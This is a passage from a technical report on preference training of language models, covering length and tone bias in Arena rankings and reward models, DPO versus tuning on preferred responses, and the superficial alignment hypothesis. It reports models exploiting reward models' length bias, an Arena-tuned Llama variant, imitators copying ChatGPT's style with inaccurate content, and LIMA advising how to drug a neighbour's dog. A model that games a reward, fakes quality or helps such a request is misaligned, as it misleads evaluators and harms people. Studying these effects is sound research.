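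After correction for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell well behind it. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the correction for formatting than from the one for length, so plain formatting had apparently hurt its ranking more than short answers had.

These are all finished assistants, so the changes in rank don't isolate the effect of preference training. The changes do show that people, as well as judge models, reward features that a developer could train for. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. A model that works through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right, so the regression would attribute some of that success to length.

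Voters respond to tone as well. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a follow-up to the work on style, counted emojis and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. They lost to very negative replies 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

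After correcting for emojis, tone and the earlier style features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. But a cheerful reply may also be a better one. Like the earlier analysis, this one can't separate the effect of tone from that of quality.

The Llama model is a particularly clear case because its developer, Meta, had tuned it for such comparisons. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version separately and changed its rules. A high win rate can therefore come from a version of a model that the public never gets to use.

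### What remains when length no longer pays

Researchers have to change the training to find out what a model would have learned if length had not been rewarded, because correcting a win rate afterwards can't show this. Singhal and colleagues traced most of the increase in answer length to the reward models. The preference labels favoured longer answers only slightly, since always choosing the longer answer would match them 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But when the researchers drew eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

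The reward models seem to have exaggerated a weak preference for longer answers because it was the easiest pattern to learn. On most pairs, their scores for the two answers stayed close together throughout training. When they did become confident, they mostly favoured the longer answer, including in cases where the shorter one was labelled as better. Length is not the easiest pattern in every dataset, however. Short replies such as refusals are often the harmless ones, and a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons gave slightly lower scores to longer replies. PPO with that reward model did not lengthen the answers.

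Even the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, which was trained on much better labels, had a mild bias toward longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by lengthening it, other people preferred the new version 88.6% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When they improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.2% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time.

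One solution is to penalize length during training, either by subtracting a penalty from the reward or by adding a length term to the DPO loss. Simple penalties can fail. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty stopped PPO from raising the reward on two of the three datasets. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that both approaches had a limited effect over several rounds of DPO. Its method, which tries to keep the training preferences from becoming more lopsided with each round, shortened the answers more.

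*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an open assistant from Alibaba, with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. This doubled the average answer length on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version of GRPO that rescales the reward to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so longer answers can't explain the improvement. But Qwen3-8B was already a finished assistant, so the result doesn't show how much of the usual gain over SFT would remain if length were held constant.

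Other researchers have tried to remove the bias from the reward model itself. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested this approach on a version of Llama 3 that had been through SFT but not RLHF. Tuning with Skywork, an existing reward model, gave a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval than tuning with the debiased reward model. The debiased model gave the highest length-controlled win rate, but a developer who looked only at raw win rates would have chosen Skywork instead.

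A simpler method gives the clearest comparison with SFT. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from their datasets until the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer, and by similar amounts. On Stack, the model trained on the balanced data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, about a quarter shorter than the SFT model's, and beat the standard PPO model 57% of the time. The SFT model beat standard PPO only 42% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the balanced model would beat SFT about 65% of the time. The judges were again simulated, but a preference for long answers can't explain this advantage over SFT.

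The other two datasets gave worse results. On RLCD, the reward model still strongly favoured long answers after balancing, and the tuned model lost to standard PPO, though by less than the SFT model did. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model chose the better answer only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance, so without length as a cue it had learned almost nothing about which answers people preferred.

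## Would supervised tuning on only the preferred responses do as well?

Preferred-only tuning is SFT on only the chosen responses in a preference dataset. It comes close to DPO in some experiments and does far worse in others, depending mostly on whether the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes.

Comparing DPO with supervised tuning on only the preferred responses is the cleanest test of what preferences add. Both methods can start from the same model and use the same prompts and preferred responses, so if DPO does better, the rejected responses must have helped. The match isn't perfect, since DPO processes twice as much text per example and each method needs its own training settings, but few other comparisons hold so much constant.

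### What a rejected response adds

Each step of SFT changes the model's weights in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen response fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇. DPO uses the difference between two gradients:

SFT step ∝ ∇ log p(chosen)

DPO step ∝ w · [ ∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected) ]

The weight w is 0.5 at the start of training and approaches 0 once the chosen response has gained much more probability than the rejected one.

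The subtraction removes much of what the two responses have in common. If both begin with the same ten words, the gradients from those words cancel exactly. After the responses diverge, shared features such as a friendly tone or a numbered list cancel only roughly. The remaining gradient mostly reflects what sets the chosen response apart. SFT raises the probability of the whole chosen response, including any parts that are worse than what the model usually writes.

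The three-answer example from the start of the report's subject shows how much information the rejected responses can hold. Suppose the SFT model writes two answers to the prompt, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks one. With unlimited pairs of this kind, the two methods would lead to these shares:

| Answer | SFT model | Preferred-only tuning | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
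| Excellent | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Adequate | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Adequate answers make up 69% of the chosen responses because the model writes many of them. They also make up 71% of the rejected responses, so the judge doesn't favour them, but preferred-only tuning can't learn this because it doesn't use the rejected responses. Excellent answers make up 28% of the chosen responses and only 12% of the rejected ones. The preferred-only model would beat the SFT model in 54% of comparisons, and reliably distinguishing that rate from 50% would take more than 500 comparisons. DPO would win 58% or 69%, depending on β.

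### The first comparison

Rafailov and colleagues included preferred-only tuning as a baseline when they introduced DPO. They trained an SFT model further on only the chosen Reddit summaries, which did not improve it significantly. DPO and PPO, applied to the same model, produced summaries that beat the references in 61% and 57% of comparisons, respectively.

The worked example predicts roughly this result. The preference pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers had compared summaries written by a similarly trained model. The chosen summaries were therefore only somewhat better than those the SFT model could already write, so imitating them could not change much.

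The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's 170,000 conversations and Pythia-2.8B, a small base model. It first tuned the model on only the preferred responses, then applied DPO. DPO was the only method that beat the dataset's chosen responses without unusually heavy computation. A model trained only to imitate those responses would be expected to win half the time at best, unless it was more consistent than their source. Best-of-128, which selects from 128 of the preferred-only model's answers, did about as well as DPO, so the preferred-only model could write winning answers but seldom did.

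GPT-4 was the judge in both experiments, and it favoured preference-trained summaries over SFT summaries more than people did. The human raters compared DPO, PPO and SFT, but not preferred-only tuning. The size of DPO's advantage over preferred-only tuning is therefore uncertain, though its direction is consistent with the theory.

DPO also kept an advantage over PPO on news articles, which neither model had trained on. It beat the human-written highlights 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. There was no preferred-only result for news.

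### Chosen responses from weaker models

Geng and colleagues made the contrast much sharper by using chosen responses that were worse than the model's own. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by various language models, and removed every response from a model ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They then tuned two finished Llama assistants on the remaining pairs.

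| Model and further training | MMLU (knowledge) | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 62.9 | 18.7 | 57.8 |
| After preferred-only tuning | 61.8 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| After DPO | 64.0 | 22.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.8 | 24.9 | 63.9 |
| After preferred-only tuning | 65.7 | 8.9 | 56.1 |
| After DPO | 72.0 | 26.3 | 64.5 |

Supervised tuning (SFT) on only the preferred responses lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points on average, while DPO on the same pairs raised it by 0.6. SFT could hardly have helped here, because it trained good assistants to write like weaker ones. The differences between the responses were still useful, but a developer who had tried only SFT would have concluded that the data were worthless.

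The researchers then replaced quality with a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer before any further training.

| Further training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
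| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on three-heading answers lowered the average number of headings in the model's answers towards three. DPO with the same chosen answers raised the average to 81.1, although no answer in its training pairs had more than three headings. Reversing the preference lowered the average, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the difference in headings within the pairs caused DPO's effect.

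The model had learned that more headings were better, which no single answer demonstrated. It also overshot, turning nearly every word into a heading. A preference for three headings over two shows which way to move but not how far. Going beyond the data is welcome when it makes answers more accurate, but the same process can exaggerate any small difference in style. SFT did not copy its data precisely in this experiment either, since training on answers with nine headings led the model to write almost 25.

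### How large a difference, and how good a response?

To learn which pairs are useful, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 assistants, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and paired their responses in all 21 combinations, always treating the larger model's response as the chosen one. In a check on one pairing, GPT-4o agreed with this rule of thumb 80.5% of the time. The researchers tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on each dataset and had GPT-4o score a sample of each Qwen model's responses on a scale of 1 to 5.

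DPO's results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.4 points below the student on 11 benchmarks, yet using its responses as the chosen ones raised the student's average by 2.1 points when the rejected ones came from an even smaller model.

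SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the student more than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model. However, the student had already had SFT on strong data, which may have left less room for further SFT to improve it.

DPO made the student worse in two cases, when the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones came from either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own. SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's responses improved the student, so discarding the rejected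 responses worked better for these pairs.

Geng and colleagues also proved that weak pairs can improve a stronger student in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. In this setting, a model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Suppose the student is 80% accurate, while the teachers supplying the chosen and rejected labels are 67% and 60% accurate. Copying the better teacher pulls the student's accuracy towards 67%. Preference training instead moves the student along the difference between the two teachers, which always points partly in the correct direction because the better teacher is closer to it. The rest of the difference is noise, which rarely lines up with the student's mistakes when there are many dimensions, so the student improves if training stops before the noise builds up.

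Logistic regression is much simpler than a language model, but later experiments support the main finding. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), SFT on chosen responses from a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the scores of two 8-billion-parameter models on almost every task, but preference tuning on the full pairs raised their scores overall. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that pairs from weaker models also work for reasoning problems with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a practical use. The models' developers had responses that were no longer effective for training, so they paired them with worse ones and used DPO.

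### When the chosen responses are good

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, while the rejected ones matter much less.

They tuned the same Tülu 3 SFT model on prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and the much smaller Open Assistant 2. For each prompt, they had five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They used the best response for SFT and as the chosen response for DPO, so their results include a direct test of tuning on only the preferred responses. In one version of DPO, the rejected response was the worst of the five. In another, which they call online DPO, the model being trained generated a new rejected response each time.

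| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU | IFEval (precise instructions) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, preferred-only | 18.7 | 78.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 |
| Open Assistant 2, DPO, worst rejected | 20.9 | 78.4 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 |
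| UltraFeedback, preferred-only | 35.8 | 79.5 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO, worst rejected | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 79.7 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |

On UltraFeedback, preferred-only tuning achieved nearly all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark could reasonably have skipped DPO. But preferred-only tuning did less well elsewhere. DPO with the worst response as the rejected one scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons. On IFEval, it raised the UltraFeedback model's score by 3.1 points, while preferred-only tuning left the score about the same.

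Online DPO and preferred-only tuning gave almost the same results on every benchmark, and Pan and colleagues have a mathematical explanation. When β is small, the weight w stays near 0.5 for every pair, so each step raises the probability of a chosen response and lowers the probability of one the model has just written. Lowering the probability of random samples from the model has no effect on average. Common responses are lowered more often than rare ones, but probabilities must add up to one, so each response gains as much when others are lowered as it loses when it is lowered itself. This leaves only the SFT step and a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

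The same cancellation does not occur when the rejected responses come from a fixed set written by other models. The experiments with weaker models used such a set, so the online result does not contradict their findings.

The two studies also agree that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses helps little once the gap is large enough. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical and used worse rejected ones, the AlpacaEval score rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points, compared with 7.1 to 8.7 points when they improved the chosen responses and kept the gap about the same.

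The two studies disagree more about the value of very good chosen responses. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit once the chosen responses were as good as the student's own. The choice of benchmark explains part of this. When Pan and colleagues kept the worst response as the rejected one and replaced low-quality chosen UltraFeedback responses with the best ones, the AlpacaEval score rose from 25.8 to 36.5, but GSM8K rose only from 79.3 to 80.4 and IFEval from 76.5 to 77.4. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, so a large gain on AlpacaEval alone would have been much less visible in their results.

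Pan and colleagues go further and argue that the quality of the chosen responses puts a ceiling on DPO. This is harder to accept. They derive the ideal result of DPO, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other:

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) · [ share among chosen / share among rejected ]^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, p₀ cancels and the ideal model reproduces the chosen responses, as SFT would. But according to the paper, developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent is 10, so if a kind of answer is 10% more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, its probability is multiplied by 2.6 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The formula therefore allows DPO to go far beyond the chosen responses, as it did with the headings.

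The results conflict mostly because the comparisons were made under different conditions. If the chosen responses are much better than the student model's own, imitating them already teaches it a great deal, and using the rejected responses too adds a modest amount. If the chosen responses are no better than the student's own, it can learn something useful only from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

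### Training on the model's own best answers

Developers can also obtain better chosen responses from the model itself. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) uses best-of-N to select an answer to each prompt, then trains the model on the selected answers with SFT. Developers can repeat this process with the improved model. Meta's researchers used several rounds of a similar method, which they called rejection sampling, for the chat models in *Llama 2* before they added PPO.

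The losing answers still affect what the model learns, even though it never trains on them, because a winner has to beat them. In the three-answer example, a perfect judge would choose an excellent answer 36% of the time when picking the best of two, and 83% of the time when picking the best of eight. Two rounds of best-of-two would reach 59%, the same as one round of best-of-four. Discarding the losers is therefore much less wasteful when there are many of them, though the model still has to write an excellent answer now and then.

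Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, compared this kind of training with DPO and reinforcement learning on factual questions. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and a judge model marked each answer right or wrong. The models therefore learned from correctness, which leaves less room for taste than a preference label does. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in the training data.

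The table gives the average accuracy of three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. No method made much difference on a fourth, much harder set, SimpleQA.

| Training | Source of the answers | Trains on wrong answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.7% |
| SFT | Fixed dataset | No | 36.4% |
| DPO | Fixed dataset | Yes | 34.7% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Latest version of the model | No | 38.0% |
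| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Latest version of the model | Yes | 43.8% |

DPO was slightly worse than SFT here, so the rejected answers gave no advantage when the pairs were fixed. SFT on the model's own correct answers did better than either, but achieved less than half the gain from reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best because it combines fresh answers with feedback on the wrong ones.

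The wrong answers may not explain all of the gain from that last step. Pushing down equally on all of a model's own samples has no effect on average, so on any one question, rewarding only the correct answers moves the model in the same average direction as also penalising the wrong ones. Including the wrong answers makes the updates less noisy. GRPO in its usual form also gives more weight to questions that the model seldom gets right, and these were especially valuable. Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain.

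The improvement came mainly from raising the probability of answers the models could already produce. Before reinforcement learning, the models could usually find these answers when given 256 attempts at a question. This fits the earlier formula, in which tuning reweights a model's existing possible outputs.

### Using both

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training needs an SFT stage first. The base Mistral-7B model was trained on UltraFeedback's 63,000 preference pairs, either directly or after SFT on UltraChat, which has 200,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the SFT data were not the preferred responses from UltraFeedback, the experiment tests the effect of skipping SFT and doesn't show how well tuning on only the preferred responses would do.

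Without SFT, DPO produced a poor conversational model, judging by GPT-4's scores on the dialogue test MT-Bench. Two related methods, CPO and KTO, did about as well without SFT as with it. CPO adds an SFT loss on the chosen response to its preference loss, so it still includes tuning on the preferred responses. KTO has no SFT loss and learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so adding an SFT loss can't be the only way to make up for skipping the SFT stage.

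The results were different on MMLU, a test of knowledge. The SFT model scored 60.9, SFT followed by DPO scored 59.9, and DPO directly from the base model scored 63.1. Saeidi and colleagues suggest that SFT is enough for such a test, because no preference method improved on it when applied afterwards. But all four preference methods they tried scored above 62 when applied directly to the base model. SFT may have made the model lose some knowledge that direct preference training preserved.

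*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) did use the preferred responses for both supervised tuning and DPO. Its Qwen base model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 17.1 on IFEval. Supervised tuning on the preferred responses from UltraFeedback raised the score to 23.0, and DPO then raised it to 25.3. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore came from supervised tuning on preferred responses alone. This was a single run of a very small model, but the result fits the pattern, because an untuned base model has a lot to learn from competent answers.

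It is also possible to combine the two losses in one stage:

combined loss = DPO loss + λ · SFT loss on the chosen response

The SFT term guards against a weakness of DPO, which can reduce its loss by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, adding the SFT term raised the IFEval score from 25.3 to 26.0 for the small model and from 72.7 to 73.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

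λ determines which loss dominates. With λ at 1 and β at 0.1, which Cho and colleagues describe as common settings, the SFT loss pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does. The combination is then mostly preferred-only tuning with a weak push against the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports testing five values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5, of which 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.

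## Is a small set of good demonstrations enough?

A thousand good demonstrations, or even three in a prompt, can make a strong base model answer much like an assistant. They improve its accuracy at mathematics far less, and win rates often don't show this difference.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means tuning a base model into an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a forum argument as readily as a patient explanation. If the hypothesis is right, tuning mainly teaches it to write the explanation.

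If that is right, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough, but this doesn't strictly follow. A model could get all its ability from pretraining and still need thousands of examples before it used that ability reliably. A few examples could also be enough to satisfy judges even when the model lacks the ability. Evidence about where abilities come from should therefore be kept separate from evidence about how many examples a model needs.

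### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of academic language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the answers had a uniform style. For example, the researchers kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers that were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long and not written in the first person.

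They then tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on this set with SFT. As training went on, the model's loss on unseen Stack Exchange answers rose while the quality of its own answers improved, much as Ouyang and colleagues had seen with InstructGPT. The LIMA researchers therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 development prompts, so human judgements of the model's answers helped select it even though it had no preference optimization.

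The test used 300 new prompts, 230 from a second group of the paper's authors and 70 from Reddit. The two groups had been in contact before writing, and the paper acknowledges that this left some shared assumptions in the data. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answer with another system's and marked which was significantly better, or that neither was.

LIMA won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. A tie meant that the crowdworker found neither answer significantly better, so a slightly worse answer from LIMA could still count in its favour. GPT-4's answer was significantly better in the other 57% of cases.

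Ties probably made up more than half of the 43%. When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred LIMA's answer to its own only 19% of the time. If people chose LIMA outright about as often, counting each tie as half a win would give LIMA a win rate of about 31%. That is still impressive for a model tuned on 1,000 examples, but well below the 50% that would mean parity.

LIMA's 65% against DaVinci003, which the paper treats as a striking victory over preference optimization, could reflect LLaMA's pretraining as much as LIMA's tuning, because DaVinci003 had a different base model. Of the five systems in the comparison, only Alpaca 65B shared LIMA's base model. It was also an SFT model, which the researchers had tuned on 52,000 examples from an existing dataset, and its answers tended to lose to LIMA's. The controlled part of the study therefore shows that a small, careful set of demonstrations can produce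 better answers than a much larger one.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. Half were excellent, and 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed. The model was less dependable on sensitive requests, for which it had only 13 training examples. It responded safely to 24 of 30 such prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. One user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog, and LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

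### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set:

- Varied Stack Exchange questions gave clearly better results than wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something.
- Filtered Stack Exchange answers gave results half a point better than unfiltered ones.

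Increasing the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

The grading scale limits what these results can show. The instructions for the top grade call for "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", so ChatGPT was grading format as well as content. The filter also selected for style and length, in addition to votes. Scores on a test that rewards format will level off once the model has learned the format, even if its accuracy could still improve.

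Small additions had large effects when they showed the model a new form of answer. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. The researchers added 30 dialogues and trained the model again from the base. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In earlier trials, six examples with unusual formatting requirements had taught the model to write structured documents, including a marketing plan, though none of the six was a marketing plan. Thirty dialogues seem too few to have taught LLaMA to converse from nothing, so the dialogue result is the paper's best evidence that the ability came from pretraining.

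### Three examples in a prompt

If tuning only selects a style, a prompt might do the same. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured what tuning changes. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's preference-trained assistant, answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most likely token. At every position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

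The assistant's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember", which organise an answer, make it polite or introduce a refusal. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model's choices matched the assistant's on "Chihuahua" and on the animal's size. The two models differed most near the start of an answer. Vicuna, tuned from the same base model by SFT alone, had a similarly small share of changed tokens.

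This supports the hypothesis, but the percentages make the models look more alike than they are. At each position the base model continued text that the assistant had written, and a good next word is much easier to find after a good opening. The count also weights every token equally, so one changed digit hardly affects the percentage even though it can make a calculation wrong.

Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the same style without tuning. Their method, URIAL, gives the base model a prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing general instructions and three questions with sample answers. The sample answers open in a friendly tone, use numbered points where they suit the question, and end with a summary or caution. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the model's responses to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

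| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (Vicuna, SFT); 4.47 (Llama-2-chat, SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (Llama-2-chat, SFT and RLHF) |

The two stronger base models did slightly better with three examples than their official tuned versions did. Longer answers can't explain the result at 70 billion parameters, because URIAL's averaged 171 words and the tuned model's averaged 258. The style of the examples evidently mattered a lot. Llama-2-7B scored 3.18 with plainly written examples and 3.72 with examples chosen for their similarity to each question. Both scores were well below its score with URIAL's fixed examples, though URIAL also had the general instructions.

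URIAL still depended indirectly on preference data. Its examples imitate ChatGPT and similar assistants, and Lin and colleagues attribute these assistants' frequent use of lists to reward models. URIAL therefore borrowed a style that people like from models already trained on preferences. The researchers also advise against using URIAL as a universal replacement for tuning, since tasks such as coding and mathematics may still need tuning.

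### Better-tuned models pull ahead

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models using MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10.

| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, official tuned version | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, official tuned version |
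|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the tuned model on the first reply only with Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's first-reply score rose by 1.59 points, while URIAL's rose by only 0.10. URIAL may therefore have done well early on partly because the tuned models it was compared with were weak. The comparison can't show whether better demonstrations, better preference training or something else made the newer tuned models stronger.

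URIAL's second replies were much worse, probably because its examples contain only one exchange each. Adding a follow-up question and answer to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

The examples also helped less than they had seemed to. Lin and colleagues had sampled at temperature 0 and penalised repeated words. With these settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first reply without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. This weakens the case for URIAL but supports the hypothesis, because it means an untuned model can already follow instructions fairly well. The tuned model's scores hardly changed with the sampling settings, so part of what tuning provides is reliability when sampling is more random.

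Zhao and colleagues also altered the examples to see what the model learned from them. Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.99 on first replies with the three correct examples and 6.94 with the answers alone. It scored 6.24 when each question was paired with an answer to a different question of the same type, so that the style was suitable but the content was wrong, and 4.13 when the answers came from unrelated types of question. The model learned mostly what an answer should look like, as the hypothesis predicts, although mismatched content did some harm.

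Zhao and colleagues found that adding examples to a prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30, while tuning kept improving results as they increased the data to 4,000 examples. On Mistral's first replies, the two methods were about equal up to 50 examples, after which tuning was better. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least 2,000 tuning examples to match a prompt with 20 or 30. Tuning also improved second replies, even though its examples contained only single exchanges, while long prompts made second replies worse. These results are compatible with LIMA's plateau because Zhou and colleagues tested quantity only with 2,000 or more examples, and much of the improvement that Zhao and colleagues measured may already have happened by then.

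### The right style with the wrong facts

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model gains from copying a better one. They used SFT to train GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT answers collected from public sources, including about 50,000 shared conversations. The demonstrations therefore came from a preference-trained assistant.

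Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. When asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another, the imitator copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely inaccurate. Raters without the relevant expertise could easily miss this. The researchers had removed coding prompts because crowdworkers couldn't reliably judge the answers.

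This paper's main result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis very well, although the paper is often cited as an objection to LIMA. SFT taught the model a style and left its general knowledge about the same as it was after pretraining. But the result does undermine LIMA's evidence. If an imitator can come close to ChatGPT in crowdworkers' ratings without matching its knowledge, LIMA's own crowdworker results don't show that it had the abilities of its rivals.

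Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. The researchers generated 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. A model trained on them improved greatly on that test and approached ChatGPT's accuracy. The training may have taught the model new facts or taught it to retrieve facts it already had. The second explanation fits the hypothesis more easily, but we can't tell from the accuracy score which is correct.

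### Reasoning that keeps improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim about quantity on tasks with checkable answers. They tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that need several steps. In each case performance roughly followed a power law:

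performance ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it kept rising within the tested range.

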